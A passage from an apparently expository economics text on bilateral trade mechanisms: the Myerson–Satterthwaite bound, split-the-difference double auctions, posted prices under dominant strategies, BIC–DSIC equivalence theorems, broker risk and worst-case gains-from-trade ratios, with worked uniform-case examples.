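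If the payments must balance exactly, she has to know the size of the gain, and the mechanism then splits it equally. Nakamura shows that here too she needs at least this much information.

Even the looser bounds require a lot of information. The designer must know them for each pair of traders before she asks for their reports, whereas a prior describes only the population the traders come from. Someone who knows that this buyer and this seller would gain between $5,000 and $10,000 from a deal, if they gain at all, already knows much of what the reports were supposed to reveal. A designer will seldom know this much about an ordinary sale, so she must either provide the subsidy or give up some of the trades.

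## One buyer and one seller: the best mechanism of each kind

A designer who has no subsidy and does not know the traders' values must forgo some worthwhile trades, ideally those with the smallest gains. In the uniform case, she can keep up to 84 percent of the first-best gains with a Bayesian incentive-compatible mechanism. If she requires dominant strategies and payments that balance exactly, she can only set a price in advance, which keeps at most 75 percent in the same case.

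### The Bayesian optimum

Every trade has a cost in information rent. When a buyer with value v gets the good more often, the payment formula raises the utility of every buyer with a higher value, because those buyers could imitate her. For each buyer at v there are (1 − G(v))/g(v) buyers above her, where g is the density of values. After allowing for their rents, the designer collects less than v from the trade:

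buyer's virtual value = v − (1 − G(v))/g(v).

A trade with a seller of cost c also raises the utility of every seller with a lower cost, so the designer pays more than c for it:

seller's virtual cost = c + F(c)/f(c),

where f is the density of costs. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that a trading rule that is monotone on average needs no subsidy if and only if the virtual value exceeds the virtual cost, or equals it, on average over the trades.

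In the uniform case, the virtual value is 2v − 1 and the virtual cost is 2c, so each trade adds 2(v − c) − 1 to the budget. A trade at v = 0.8 and c = 0.1 adds 0.4, and one at v = 0.8 and c = 0.5 subtracts 0.4. Trades in which value exceeds cost by more than 1/2 therefore pay for trades with a smaller gap.

The gain from a trade and its contribution to the budget both depend only on the gap, and both rise with it. If a rule allows a trade with a small gap and refuses one with a larger gap, allowing the larger one instead would increase both. The best rule therefore allows every trade with a gap of at least some cut-off d. The density of a positive gap x is 1 − x, so the gaps of at least d average (1 + 2d)/3. The budget balances when this average is 1/2, which gives d = 1/4. Trade then occurs with probability (1 − d)²/2 = 9/32, and because the average gap is 1/2, expected gains are 9/64.

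For other priors, Myerson and Satterthwaite multiply both rent terms by the same factor α, between 0 and 1, and allow a trade when the adjusted value exceeds the adjusted cost. At α = 0, every worthwhile trade takes place, but the mechanism runs a deficit. Raising α rules out some of these trades and shrinks the deficit, which reaches zero at α = 1/3 in the uniform case. The method works whenever virtual values and virtual costs increase with type, as they do for many distributions.

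The same calculation shows that, in the uniform case, a small subsidy from an outsider would raise the expected gains by 50 cents per dollar. The return falls quickly as the subsidy grows, and the full subsidy of 1/6 that the first best requires would add only 0.026 to the gains, or about 16 cents per dollar.

### Sealed bids that reach it

The split-the-difference double auction can carry out the rule. The buyer submits a sealed bid and the seller submits a sealed ask, and if the bid is at least as high as the ask, the good sells at the midpoint. This is the k-double auction with k = 1/2, where k is the fraction of the distance from the ask to the bid at which the price is set. In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) found equilibria of sealed-offer bargaining in which each trader's offer rises with their own value or cost and depends on their beliefs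 about the other trader.

In the uniform case, they found an equilibrium in which the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4 and the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12. To check the buyer's side, suppose that she expects such asks, which spread evenly from 1/4 to 11/12. If she raises her bid b slightly, she wins over a few more sellers, and each of these extra trades is worth v − b to her. But she also pays half of the increase on every trade that she would have made anyway, with asks between 1/4 and b. The two effects cancel when

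v − b = (b − 1/4)/2,

so b = 2v/3 + 1/12. The seller's calculation mirrors hers.

A buyer with v = 0.8 bids about 0.617, below his value, and a seller with c = 0.5 asks about 0.583, above his cost, so they trade at 0.6. If the seller's cost were 0.6, he would ask 0.65, and they would miss a trade worth 0.2. They trade exactly when v − c is at least 1/4. Buyers with values below 1/4 and sellers with costs above 3/4 never trade, so the lowest-value buyer and the highest-cost seller gain nothing, as the optimum requires. Myerson and Satterthwaite conclude that no equilibrium of any bargaining game with voluntary participation gives higher expected gains in this case.

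The revelation principle turns the auction into an honest mechanism, in which a coordinator makes these offers on the traders' behalf. The good changes hands when v − c is at least 1/4, at a price of

(v + c + 1/2)/3.

Each trader reports honestly because the coordinator already shades the offers as much as the trader would want. But honesty is the best choice only on average over the other trader's possible reports. If the buyer with v = 0.8 learned that the seller had reported 0.1, she would claim a value of 0.35, the lowest that still secures the trade, and pay about 0.32 instead of 0.47.

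The auction also has less efficient equilibria. Suppose the buyer bids 1/2 if his value is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise, while the seller asks 1/2 if her cost is at most 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Neither can gain by deviating, and the outcome is the same as under a posted price of 1/2, with expected gains of 1/8. The auction therefore achieves the second best only if the traders coordinate on the right equilibrium.

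### Only posted prices survive

Suppose that honesty must be a dominant strategy for both traders, that the buyer's payment must always equal the seller's receipt, and that neither trader may ever lose by taking part. If they don't trade, no money can change hands, because any payment to one trader would come from the other, who would then lose by taking part.

Hagerty and Rogerson (1987), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, showed that these requirements leave essentially only posted prices. Dobzinski and Shaulker call the argument for rules without lotteries a well-known observation. By the payment formula, the buyer's report cannot change what she pays for the good, and the seller's report cannot change what he receives. Since the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, neither report can change the price.

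This price is the same for every pair that trades. Suppose trade occurs both between v = 0.7 and c = 0.2 and between v = 0.9 and c = 0.6. By monotonicity, it also occurs between v = 0.9 and c = 0.2. This pair differs from the first only in the buyer's report and from the second only in the seller's report, so all three trade at the same price. The same argument works for any two trading pairs, using the higher value and the lower cost. Nobody who would accept the price can be shut out. If a seller refused such a buyer but would sell at that price to a buyer with a different value, the refused buyer would report that value instead.

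A lottery over prices also satisfies the requirements, though it can look like a more complicated mechanism. *Optimal robust bilateral trade* (Čopič and Ponsatí, 2016) describes a mechanism in which a buyer and a seller report v and c, then trade with probability v − c at the midpoint between their reports. With v = 0.8 and c = 0.5, they trade with probability 0.3 at a price of 0.65. Honesty is dominant even though the price depends on both reports, because both traders would get the same expected payoffs, whatever their types, from a price drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Such a price falls between 0.5 and 0.8 with probability 0.3, and its average within that range is 0.65.

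In the uniform case, the seller accepts a price p with probability p and the buyer accepts it with probability 1 − p. When both accept, the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by 1/2 on average, so expected gains are p(1 − p)/2. The best price is 1/2, with gains of 1/8. A lottery over prices yields the average of their gains, so it cannot do better. A price drawn uniformly from [0, 1], for example, yields 1/12. Small errors in the price reduce the gains only slightly: at p = 0.4, they are still 0.12. The seller's expected gain is highest at a price of 2/3, and the buyer's at 1/3.

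### What each requirement costs

The table compares the three outcomes in the uniform case.

| Outcome | Probability of trade | Average v − c when trade occurs | Expected gains | Share of first-best gains | Share of first-best welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First best | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 | 100% | 100% |
| Second best: trade when v − c ≥ 1/4 | 9/32 | 1/2 | 9/64 ≈ 0.141 | 84.4% | 96.1% |
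| Best posted price: 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 75% | 93.8% |

Private information eliminates 15.6 percent of the first-best gains, even under the most permissive standard. Requiring dominant strategies and exact balance removes another 9.4 percent of the first-best gains. This further loss is one ninth of the second-best gains, or about 11 percent, which is the figure *A Revelation Principle for Dominant Strategy Implementation* (Schwartz and Wen, 2008) gives for the loss from a dominant-strategy mechanism. Čopič and Ponsatí report a loss of more than half, but their accepted manuscript puts the second-best gains at 9/32, which is the probability of trade.

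Both mechanisms without a subsidy have an average gap between v and c of 1/2 per trade, so the second best does better only because it makes more trades. The posted price rules out a trade between v = 0.9 and c = 0.55, because the seller's cost is above the price of 1/2, but allows one between v = 0.52 and c = 0.48, which gains only 0.04. The second best allows the first trade and rules out the second.

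No type of trader expects a lower payoff in the double auction's linear equilibrium than from the posted price. A buyer with a value v above 1/2 expects (v − 1/4)²/2 in the auction and (v − 1/2)/2 from the posted price, a difference of (v − 3/4)²/2, which is never negative. Buyers with values between 1/4 and 1/2 expect a positive payoff in the auction and nothing from the posted price. The sellers' payoffs mirror the buyers'. So if both traders believe the prior and expect the linear equilibrium, neither would prefer the posted price, whatever their types, but the posted price has the appeal of not needing those beliefs.

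A mechanism can reach welfare of 9/64 with either exact budget balance or dominant strategies, but requiring both loses 1/64. The double auction reaches 9/64 with exact balance. A dominant-strategy mechanism reaches it if a third party absorbs surpluses and deficits that cancel on average. The buyer pays c + 1/4 and the seller receives v − 1/4, so the third party collects 1/2 − (v − c) on each trade. This is positive when v − c is below 1/2 and negative when it is above, and it averages zero.

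Giving up dominant strategies for just one trader does not help in the uniform case either. With exact balance and no lotteries, that trader makes the other a take-it-or-leave-it offer from a permitted set. If the buyer makes the offer, a buyer with v = 1 who offers o trades with probability o and has expected utility o(1 − o), which is at most 1/4. By the payment formula, this utility also equals the probability of trade averaged over all buyer values. So trade occurs at most a quarter of the time, and since the average gap between value and cost in a trade is again 1/2, the gains are at most 1/8. A buyer who may offer anything offers v/2, which achieves 1/8.

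### Lotteries, several goods and gaps between types

Hagerty and Rogerson needed the word "essentially" because their proof relied on technical conditions. According to Čopič and Ponsatí, who removed these conditions, the proof covered rules without lotteries, rules that change in steps, and rules whose prices and probabilities are differentiable. When the buyer's report is fixed and the seller's reported cost rises, the probability of trade falls. If it falls by 0.2 as the cost passes 0.6, honest reporting requires the same expected payments as if the designer had drawn a price of 0.6 with probability 0.2. Adding up all the drops gives a distribution of prices, and a limiting argument extends this from steps to any rule. The same construction from the buyer's side must give the same distribution, so the distribution depends on neither report.

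They also showed that, without a prior, no posted price can be ranked above another. Moving the price from 0.4 to 0.6 helps some pairs of traders and hurts others, and only a lottery that sometimes draws a price nobody would accept is worse for everyone. The designer therefore needs a prior to choose the price, although the traders do not need one to respond to it.

When the traders exchange several goods, the same three requirements again leave a posted price, now for a fixed bundle. Hagen and Hernando-Veciana (2021) reach this result in *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices* for a seller with rising marginal costs and a buyer with falling marginal values, considering only rules without lotteries. If the bundle is two bottles of wine and a cheese for $30, the traders may exchange only certain multiples of it, each at $30 per bundle. If the buyer wants three bundles and the seller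 wants to supply two, they trade two. They cannot replace a bottle with extra cheese, even if both would prefer it.

Hagen and Hernando-Veciana also replaced exact balance with a requirement that the two traders cannot gain by coordinating their reports. VCG payments fail this test. A buyer with v = 0.8 and a seller with c = 0.5 gain 0.3 each by reporting truthfully. If they agree to report 1 and 0, the buyer pays nothing and the seller receives 1, so they gain 0.8 and 0.5 at the outsider's expense. If collusion is ruled out and the buyer never gets goods for free, prices must still be set in advance. But the buyer's price may differ from the seller's, neither has to be proportional to quantity, and the bundles on offer need only be ordered from smaller to larger.

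When there are gaps between the possible types, a dominant-strategy mechanism can do better than a posted price, but only by using lotteries. In Myerson's example, the seller's value is $0 or $80 and the buyer's is $20 or $100. The first-best gains average $35, and the best posted price, $20 or $80, achieves $30. Call the $0 seller and the $100 buyer eager, and the other two types reluctant. In Myerson's confidential scheme, two eager traders trade at $50, and an eager and a reluctant trader trade with probability 5/6 at the reluctant one's value. This achieves $33.33. If the probability is lowered to 5/8, an eager buyer who faces an eager seller gets $50 by being honest and 5/8 × $80 = $50 by claiming to be reluctant, so honesty is a dominant strategy. The payments balance exactly, nobody loses by taking part, and the expected gains are $31.25, which is $1.25 more than the best posted price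 achieves.

No posted price, fixed or random, matches the scheme with 5/8, because the price would have to be at most $20 with probability 5/8 and at least $80 with probability 5/8, and these probabilities add up to more than 1. The scheme works only because no buyer has a value strictly between $20 and $100, and no seller has a value strictly between $0 and $80. If honesty must also be best for those types, Čopič and Ponsatí's proof applies and only posted prices remain possible. Without a lottery, the mechanism must be a posted price even with these gaps, since the linking argument never uses the types in between.

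### Letting money leave the pair

Drexl and Kleiner (2015), in *Optimal private good allocation*, proved that letting a broker keep a surplus, while still forbidding a deficit, does not help the traders if the mechanism uses no lottery, whatever the prior. Take any such mechanism and let p be the lowest value at which a buyer can trade with a seller whose cost is 0. If a buyer with value v trades with a seller of cost c, she would also trade with a seller of cost 0, so v is at least p. In that trade with the cost-0 seller she pays p, and the seller receives at least c, because he could have reported c and still sold. Since there is no deficit, p is at least c. Every trade in the mechanism would therefore also happen at a posted price of p, with no money going to a broker.

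In the uniform case, Myerson and Satterthwaite's profit-maximising broker charges the buyer c + 1/2 and pays the seller v − 1/2, so trade occurs only when v − c is at least 1/2. Honesty is a dominant strategy, and the broker never loses money. The expected gains from trade are 1/12, of which the broker keeps half. A posted price of 1/2 would allow these trades and others, raising the expected gains to 1/8, and the traders would keep all of them.

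With lotteries, the broker's surplus can be useful. Schwartz and Wen (2018), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade*, found a mechanism without a deficit that yields higher expected gains than any posted price. A variation on Myerson's example, with types now free to lie anywhere between $0 and $100, shows how partial trade and a surplus can work together:

- If the buyer's value is at least $95 and the seller's cost is at most $5, they trade for certain at $50.
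- If the cost is at most $5 and the value is at least $20 but below $95, they trade with probability 0.6. The buyer then pays $20, the seller receives $5 and the broker keeps $15.
- If the value is at least $95 and the cost is above $5 but at most $80, they trade with probability 0.6. The buyer then pays $95, the seller receives $80 and the broker again keeps $15.
- Otherwise they do not trade.

A buyer who faces a seller with a cost below $5 can in effect choose between a certain purchase at $50 and a 60 percent chance of buying at $20. She prefers the certain purchase exactly when her value is above $95, so she has no reason to lie about her value. The seller's choices work the same way.

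Suppose that nearly all costs are either between $0 and $5 or between $75 and $80, and nearly all values are either between $20 and $25 or between $95 and $100. The two ranges are equally likely in each case, and types are spread evenly within each range. The mechanism's expected gains are then about $29.75, compared with $28.75 from the best posted price and $33.75 in the first best. But the broker collects $4.50 of the $29.75 on average, so the two traders end up with $25.25, less than the posted price would give them. The mechanism is therefore better than the posted price only if the broker's income counts toward welfare.

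It also depends on the traders' attitude to risk. A buyer with a value of $96 prefers a certain gain of $46 to a 60 percent chance of gaining $76, which is worth $45.60 on average, but a slight taste for gambling would reverse her choice. If honesty had to be a dominant strategy whatever the outcome of the lottery, the mechanism would be a lottery over deterministic rules. By Drexl and Kleiner's theorem, each of those rules does no better than a posted price, so the lottery would not either.

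Any gain from lotteries may be small. Drexl and Kleiner simulated a related problem, in which two people compete for a good that neither of them owns, and measured welfare after subtracting any money lost to outsiders. Lotteries made no difference in about 97 percent of cases and never raised welfare by as much as 1 percent. Whenever they helped, the best mechanism let some money leave the pair.

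## Where the two notions achieve the same welfare

In the uniform case, a mechanism can reach the second-best gains from trade with either dominant strategies or exact budget balance, but not both. An equivalence theorem extends part of this result to other priors. When traders with independent private types exchange a single good, requiring dominant strategies does not by itself reduce welfare.

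### The equivalence theorem

Manelli and Vincent (2010) proved the theorem for auctions of one good, and Gershkov and colleagues extended it to any choice among a finite number of alternatives. They assume that participants are risk-neutral and that each participant's type is a single number, which is independent of the other types and does not affect anyone else's values. Utility must also be linear in the type, meaning that under each alternative it equals a constant times the type, plus another constant, plus any money the participant receives.

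Under these conditions, every BIC mechanism has a DSIC counterpart that gives each type of each participant the same expected utility and produces the same expected surplus. The designer receives any surplus that the participants do not, so her expected revenue is also the same. If the BIC mechanism needs no subsidy on average, neither does its counterpart.

Bilateral trade meets the conditions. The two alternatives are trade and no trade. Before payments, the buyer's utility from trade is her value and the seller's utility from no trade is his cost.

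The dominant-strategy counterpart also protects traders better, because it satisfies voluntary participation ex post even if the Bayesian mechanism satisfies it only at the interim stage. Gershkov and colleagues take the average utility of a participant's lowest type and spread it over the cases in proportion to how much that type gets in each. If the average is not negative, the lowest type's utility is not negative in each case either. Higher types do at least as well, because under dominant strategies utility never falls as the type rises.

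### The same utilities from different outcomes

Earlier researchers studied a stricter form of equivalence, in which the two mechanisms choose the same outcome in every case. According to Gershkov and colleagues, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1992) showed that this equivalence generally fails unless the Bayesian rule is monotone in each participant's report.

For example, suppose two firms bid for an innovation, with values independent and uniform on [0, 1]. A regulator does not want either firm to pull too far ahead, so the higher bidder wins only if the two values differ by at most 1/2. A firm with value x wins with probability x if x is below 1/2, and 1/2 otherwise. This probability never falls as x rises, so suitable payments make the rule BIC. But against a rival with value 0.2, a report of 0.6 wins and a report of 0.8 loses, so no payments can make truthful reporting a dominant strategy.

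In the dominant-strategy counterpart, each firm has the same overall chance of winning as under the original rule, but that chance doesn't depend on its rival's report. The regulator can achieve this by tossing a coin to choose one firm and offering it the innovation at a random price between 0 and 1/2. A firm with value 0.8 gets the offer half the time and always accepts. A firm with value 0.2 also gets it half the time, but accepts only 40 percent of those offers. When these two firms meet, the original rule leaves the innovation unsold, while the counterpart sells it 70 percent of the time. When the values are 0.6 and 0.5, the original rule always picks the firm with the higher value, while the counterpart picks each firm half the time. Over all pairs of values, expected surplus is 11/24 under both rules.

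The dominant-strategy counterpart of a rule without lotteries often has to use a lottery. *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications* (Yang and Yang, 2025) studies problems with two participants and two alternatives, which include bilateral trade. It proves that a dominant-strategy mechanism without lotteries can match a Bayesian mechanism's expected utilities and surplus only if the two mechanisms choose the same outcome in every case. A designer who starts from a rule that is monotone only on average must therefore use a lottery to get dominant strategies with the same expected utilities and surplus.

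Matching utilities may not satisfy a designer who cares about the outcomes themselves, perhaps because they affect people who submit no reports. With continuous types and two alternatives, the dominant-strategy counterpart also preserves the probability that each type gets each alternative, but with more alternatives it may not. Gershkov and colleagues give an example in which two citizens choose between a tunnel, a bridge and neither. A dominant-strategy mechanism can give both citizens the same expected utilities as the Bayesian mechanism, but none can also give each type the same probabilities of getting the tunnel and the bridge.

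### Smoothing out the reversals

The two-bidder auction from the first section shows the idea of the proof. For any ε between 0 and 1/4, the following chances of winning have the same averages as the original rule, which is the case ε = 0:

| | Rival's type is low | Rival's type is high |
|---|---|---|
| Own type is low | 1/2 − ε | 1/4 + ε |
| Own type is high | 1/4 + ε | 1/2 − ε |

Gershkov and colleagues pick the rule with the smallest sum of squares, which has ε = 1/8. All four entries are then 3/8, as in the rule that made honesty a dominant strategy in the first section.

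Minimising the squares also works for larger tables. Suppose all types are equally likely, and take the rule with the smallest sum of squares among those with the same averages. If the rule is not monotone, a high type wins less often than a low type against some rival report A. Since the high type wins at least as often on average, she must win more often than the low type against some other rival report B.

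We can now raise the high type's chance against A and lower the low type's by the same small amount, which moves the two closer together. Against B, we lower the high type's chance and raise the low type's, again by that amount. Each type's average stays the same because the changes at A and B cancel, and the rival's averages stay the same because the two changes against each of his reports cancel. But moving two unequal numbers closer together without changing their sum reduces the sum of their squares, so the original rule did not have the smallest sum of squares. The rule that does must therefore be monotone in every report, and the DSIC payment formula then gives the payments.

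This argument adapts a 1991 theorem by Gutmann and colleagues. With more than two alternatives, Gershkov and colleagues shift whole lotteries over alternatives instead of single probabilities. They extend the result to continuous types by using ever finer grids, and to unequal probabilities by rescaling the types.

### The second best in dominant strategies

In the uniform case, the second-best rule is to trade when v − c is at least 1/4. This rule is already monotone in both reports, so it needs no smoothing. Under the threshold payments from the last section, the buyer pays c + 1/4 and the seller receives v − 1/4. The broker gains 1/4 when v − c = 1/4 and loses 1/2 when v = 1 and c = 0. It gains money with probability 5/32 and loses money with probability 4/32, and its expected gains and losses are both 1/48.

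Neither trader ever loses by taking part, so the posted price falls short by 1/64 only because the budget must balance exactly. By Drexl and Kleiner's theorem, letting the broker keep surpluses would not recover this loss without a lottery, so the designer must allow deficits in some cases.

By the equivalence theorem, dominant-strategy mechanisms can also achieve the second best for other independent priors, if the budget only has to balance on average. Liu and colleagues show that smoothing is often unnecessary. The second best maximises expected gains plus some multiple of expected revenue, and they find that with finitely many types this problem always has a solution that uses no lottery and is monotone in every report. Threshold payments make truthful reporting a dominant strategy under any such rule. In *Approximating Gains from Trade in Two-sided Markets via Simple Mechanisms*, Brustle,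 Cai and colleagues (2017) prove that these payments need no subsidy on average if the expected total virtual value of the trades is at least their expected total virtual cost, the same test a Bayesian mechanism must pass. Their proof covers markets with many buyers and sellers.

The designer may also give some traders, such as buyers with low values, more weight than others. Yang and Yang show that, whatever the weights, one of the best Bayesian mechanisms has a simple form. Trade occurs when the buyer's value exceeds a threshold that rises with the seller's cost. If the cost falls in a certain range, though, the designer first replaces it at random with the lowest or highest cost in that range. The probability of trade still rises with v whatever the seller reports and falls with c whatever the buyer reports, so dominant-strategy payments with the same averages exist here too.

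### Why exact balance is free for Bayesian mechanisms

A Bayesian designer who faces independent types can turn budget balance on average into exact balance without changing any trades. Börgers and Norman (2005), in *A Note on Budget Balance under Interim Participation Constraints*, give a simple proof and interpret the result as efficient risk allocation. In the uniform second best, the broker's surplus or deficit varies but averages zero. Risk-neutral traders can bear this risk without losing welfare, provided that neither trader's report affects his or her own average share of it.

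Brustle and colleagues give a formula that does this. Let T(v) be the buyer's average payment when she reports v, let S(c) be the seller's average receipt when he reports c, and let m be the average of each, which must be equal if the budget balances on average. The buyer then pays the seller

T(v)·S(c)/m.

S(c) averages m over the seller's costs, so a buyer with value v still pays T(v) on average. Likewise, a seller with cost c still receives S(c) on average. Neither trader's incentives or expected utility changes, and the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays. A payment of T(v) + S(c) − m also works, as in the expected externality mechanism, although it may be negative.

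In the uniform second best, T(v) is (v² − 1/16)/2 when v is at least 1/4, S(c) is (9/16 − c²)/2 when c is at most 3/4, and m is 9/64. The table compares three ways to pay for the same trades when the buyer's value is 0.8.

| Seller's cost | Trade | Threshold payments: buyer pays, seller receives, broker keeps | Product formula: buyer pays seller | Double auction: buyer pays seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
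| 0.1 | yes | 0.35, 0.55, −0.20 | 0.567 | 0.467 |
| 0.5 | yes | 0.75, 0.55, 0.20 | 0.321 | 0.600 |
| 0.7 | no | 0, 0, 0 | 0.074 | 0 |
| Average over all costs | 55% of the time | Buyer pays 0.289 | 0.289 | 0.289 |

Unlike threshold payments, the product formula does not protect traders from losses or make honesty a dominant strategy. A seller with a cost of 0.5 receives only 0.321, and a buyer who faces a cost of 0.7 pays 0.074 and gets nothing. If the buyer knew that the cost was 0.1, she would report 0.35, the lowest value that still secures the trade, and pay 0.059 instead of 0.567. Liu and colleagues note that the general conversion to exact balance preserves neither dominant strategies nor ex post participation.

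The double auction also balances payments exactly, and no trader ever loses by taking part, so the product formula is not always the best way to spread the payments. But honesty is not a dominant strategy in the double auction. Only posted prices make honesty dominant while also balancing payments exactly and ensuring that no trader loses by taking part.

### Could a broker carry the risk?

A broker that handles many independent pairs of traders could absorb the gains and losses. In the uniform second best, the broker's balance on each pair has a standard deviation of 3/32, or about 0.094. With 10,000 pairs, expected gains from trade are about 1,406, and the standard deviation of the broker's total balance is about 9.4. A broker with a single pair may lose 0.5 on a trade and have no later trades to recover it.

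A broker may want to be paid for taking this risk. If trade requires a gap of at least 0.3 instead of 0.25, with the payments adjusted to match, the broker earns about 0.016 per pair on average. Expected gains from trade fall from 0.141 to 0.131, about 7 percent.

Handling more pairs does not protect the broker from an error in the prior. Suppose costs are really uniform on [0, 1/2], while the broker still assumes [0, 1]. Trades in which the buyer's value far exceeds the seller's cost become more common, and the broker loses 1/96 per pair on average. Over 10,000 pairs, it loses about 104, roughly eleven times the standard deviation it planned for. The traders stay honest whatever they believe, but the broker needs the right prior to stay solvent. An exactly balanced mechanism has no broker to go bankrupt, but if it is Bayesian, the traders must have correct beliefs.

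The broker also has reason to cheat, and can do so because only it sees both reports. With v = 0.8 and c = 0.1, the buyer pays 0.35 under the rules and the seller receives 0.55, so the broker loses 0.20. If the broker instead told the buyer that the seller reported 0.55, and the seller that the buyer reported 0.35, the buyer would pay 0.80, the seller would receive 0.10, and the broker would keep 0.70. Neither trader could detect the lie from their own payment. If they suspected it, honesty would no longer be their best strategy, and they would shade their reports as bidders do when they expect to pay their own bids.

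A broker that charges the correct prices could still cancel every trade on which it would lose money. These are the trades with gaps above 1/2, and they contribute 1/12, which is 59 percent of the total expected gains of 9/64.

Publishing both reports after each trade would expose these forms of cheating, if the traders could verify that the reports were genuine. Under VCG payments, however, the two traders could still collude against the broker. With v = 0.8 and c = 0.5, if they agree that the buyer will report 1 and the seller 0, their gains rise from 0.05 each to 0.55 for the buyer and 0.25 for the seller. A posted price gives up some trades but leaves no broker's balance to exploit, which is a practical argument for exact balance that the welfare figures don't include.

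### Traders who cannot be described by one number

The equivalence can also fail when types are correlated or when values depend on other people's information. Gershkov and colleagues show that it can fail even with independent private values if a type consists of several numbers.

Their example is an auction of two identical units between two bidders. Each bidder is equally likely to value the first and second units at 1 and 1, 2 and 1, or 5 and 3. The seller must sell both units, and bidders must be willing to take part at the interim stage. A Bayesian mechanism can raise at most 191/45 (about 4.244) in expected revenue, and a dominant-strategy mechanism can raise at most 38/9 (about 4.222).

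A difference in the highest revenue refutes equivalence. Revenue is the total surplus minus the bidders' utilities, so a dominant-strategy counterpart to the revenue-maximizing Bayesian mechanism, with the same surplus and utilities, would also earn 191/45. No dominant-strategy mechanism earns that much, so no counterpart exists. Both calculations impose the same participation condition, so the gap cannot come from different rights to stay out. Equal highest revenues would not prove equivalence, because some other Bayesian mechanism might still lack a counterpart.

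Against a rival with values 1 and 1, the best Bayesian mechanism gives both units to a bidder with values 1 and 1 half the time, but to a bidder with values 2 and 1 only 45 percent of the time. Otherwise, each of these bidders gets nothing. Both units together are worth 3 to the stronger bidder, so she loses 0.15 in expected value by reporting honestly and needs a discount of at least that much to do so. But the weaker bidder loses only 0.10 by claiming to be the stronger type, so any discount above 0.10 would lead him to lie. No payments make both bidders honest if they know which rival they face. The Bayesian mechanism avoids this conflict because its honesty conditions only have to hold on average over the three possible rivals.

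The revenue gap is only 1/45, about half a percent, but the same example also shows that linear utility matters. If the three types are labeled y = 1, 2 and 5, the first unit is worth y and both units together are worth y²/6 + y/2 + 4/3. Each type is now a single number, but the value of two units is not linear in it. Relabeling does not change the incentives, so the revenue gap remains.

Whitmeyer (2026), in *Wherefore BIC = DIC?*, found the exact boundary for finite sets of types and outcomes, assuming independent types. A dominant-strategy counterpart exists for every Bayesian mechanism, whatever the number of participants, the alternatives and the prior, if and only if a participant of type t gets utility from outcome x of the form

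M(t)·f(x) + m(t) + g(x).

All types must therefore share one scale, f, for comparing outcomes, and may differ only in the weight M they put on it. The term m(t) does not depend on the outcome, and g(x) is the same for every type, so neither makes the types' preferences differ.

The two-unit auction fails this test. Compared with the weakest type, the type with values 2 and 1 gains an extra 1 from either one or two units, while the type with values 5 and 3 gains an extra 4 from one unit and an extra 6 from two. These pairs would be proportional if the types differed only in the weight on a common scale. The example has three types and three outcomes (no unit, one or two), and no smaller example can fail, because Whitmeyer shows that the form above always exists if there are only two types or only two outcomes.

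Requiring dominant strategies while keeping each type's expected utility the same can reduce total surplus. In Whitmeyer's example, two people choose among three alternatives, and each has one of three equally likely types. One Bayesian mechanism always picks the best alternative, for an expected surplus of 2/3. Any dominant-strategy mechanism that gives each type the same expected utility achieves at most 5/9, even with lotteries. A dominant-strategy mechanism with VCG payments would still be efficient, but it would change at least one type's expected utility.

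When a single good is sold, each trader has only two possible outcomes, ending up with the good or not, so Whitmeyer's condition always holds. A buyer choosing between two different houses has three possible outcomes, and her values for the houses may vary separately, so the condition can fail. Whitmeyer's theorem implies that some market with such buyers has a Bayesian mechanism with no dominant-strategy counterpart, but in a particular housing market every Bayesian mechanism may still have one.

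## How much can be lost in the worst case

In the uniform case, a posted price achieves 75 percent of the first-best gains from trade and the second best achieves 84 percent. Under other priors, these shares can be much lower. The worst-case ratio of a class of mechanisms is the lowest share of the first best it achieves over all pairs of independent priors, when the designer knows both priors and picks the best mechanism in the class. This ratio can be very different for gains from trade than for welfare.

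### The second best secures at least half the gains

In 2026, Liu and colleagues proved that the second best achieves at least half of the first-best gains from trade for any independent priors, as long as the first-best gains are finite. No larger share can be guaranteed for all priors. Earlier work had placed the worst-case share between 31.7 and 73.6 percent.

Their proof scores each trading rule by its expected gains plus λ times its expected budget surplus, where λ is the amount of gains that one extra unit of surplus is worth. By linear-programming duality, the second-best gains equal the highest score any monotone rule can reach, minimized over λ. To prove that the second-best gains are at least half the first-best gains, it is therefore enough to find, for every λ, a monotone rule that scores at least half the first-best gains, even if that rule runs a deficit. A rule's surplus is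 its gains minus the traders' information rents, so its score is (1 + λ) times its gains minus λ times the rents.

Liu and colleagues then use a minimax theorem to choose the rule from λ and the seller's prior alone. The margin by which the score exceeds the target is an average over buyer values, weighted by the buyer's prior, so the rule works for every buyer prior if it meets the target at each buyer value.

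They build such a rule from the lowest buyer value up. Suppose λ = 1 and the seller's cost is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent. A buyer with value 1 can gain only from a seller with cost 0. The first-best gains at this value are 0.1, so the target is 0.05. If the two trade with probability x, the score is 2 × 0.1x, which meets the target at x = 1/4. At value 2 the first-best gains are 0.4 and the target is 0.2. Trade with the zero-cost seller now adds 0.4x to the score, but this buyer could have claimed a value of 1, so she must receive a rent of 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.025. The target therefore requires 0.4x − 0.025 = 0.2, or x = 9/16. At value 3, x rises to 31/32. At value 4, the zero-cost seller always trades and a seller with cost 1 trades with probability 11/32.

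Each step makes later steps harder, because more trade at low values gives high-value buyers more rent. The difficult part of the proof is showing that the procedure never runs out of sellers who could usefully trade more. Liu and colleagues suppose that it does for some seller prior, take the failing example with the fewest cost levels, and delete one level. The smaller example also fails, which contradicts the choice of the smallest. The figure of one half comes from the case where only the zero-cost seller can usefully trade. That seller's required probability of trade is the target share times a number that is always below 2, so a target of one half keeps the probability below 1.

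### Priors that cost half the gains

To show that the half cannot be improved, Liu and colleagues use priors that mirror each other, with the seller's cost distributed like 1 minus the buyer's value. For z between 0 and 1, the buyer's value exceeds z with probability

[kε / (kε + (1 + k)z)]^(k/(1 + k)),

where k and ε are positive numbers and ε is tiny. Most buyers have values near 0, but with a small probability P the value is exactly 1. Most sellers have costs near 1, and with the same probability P the cost is exactly 0.

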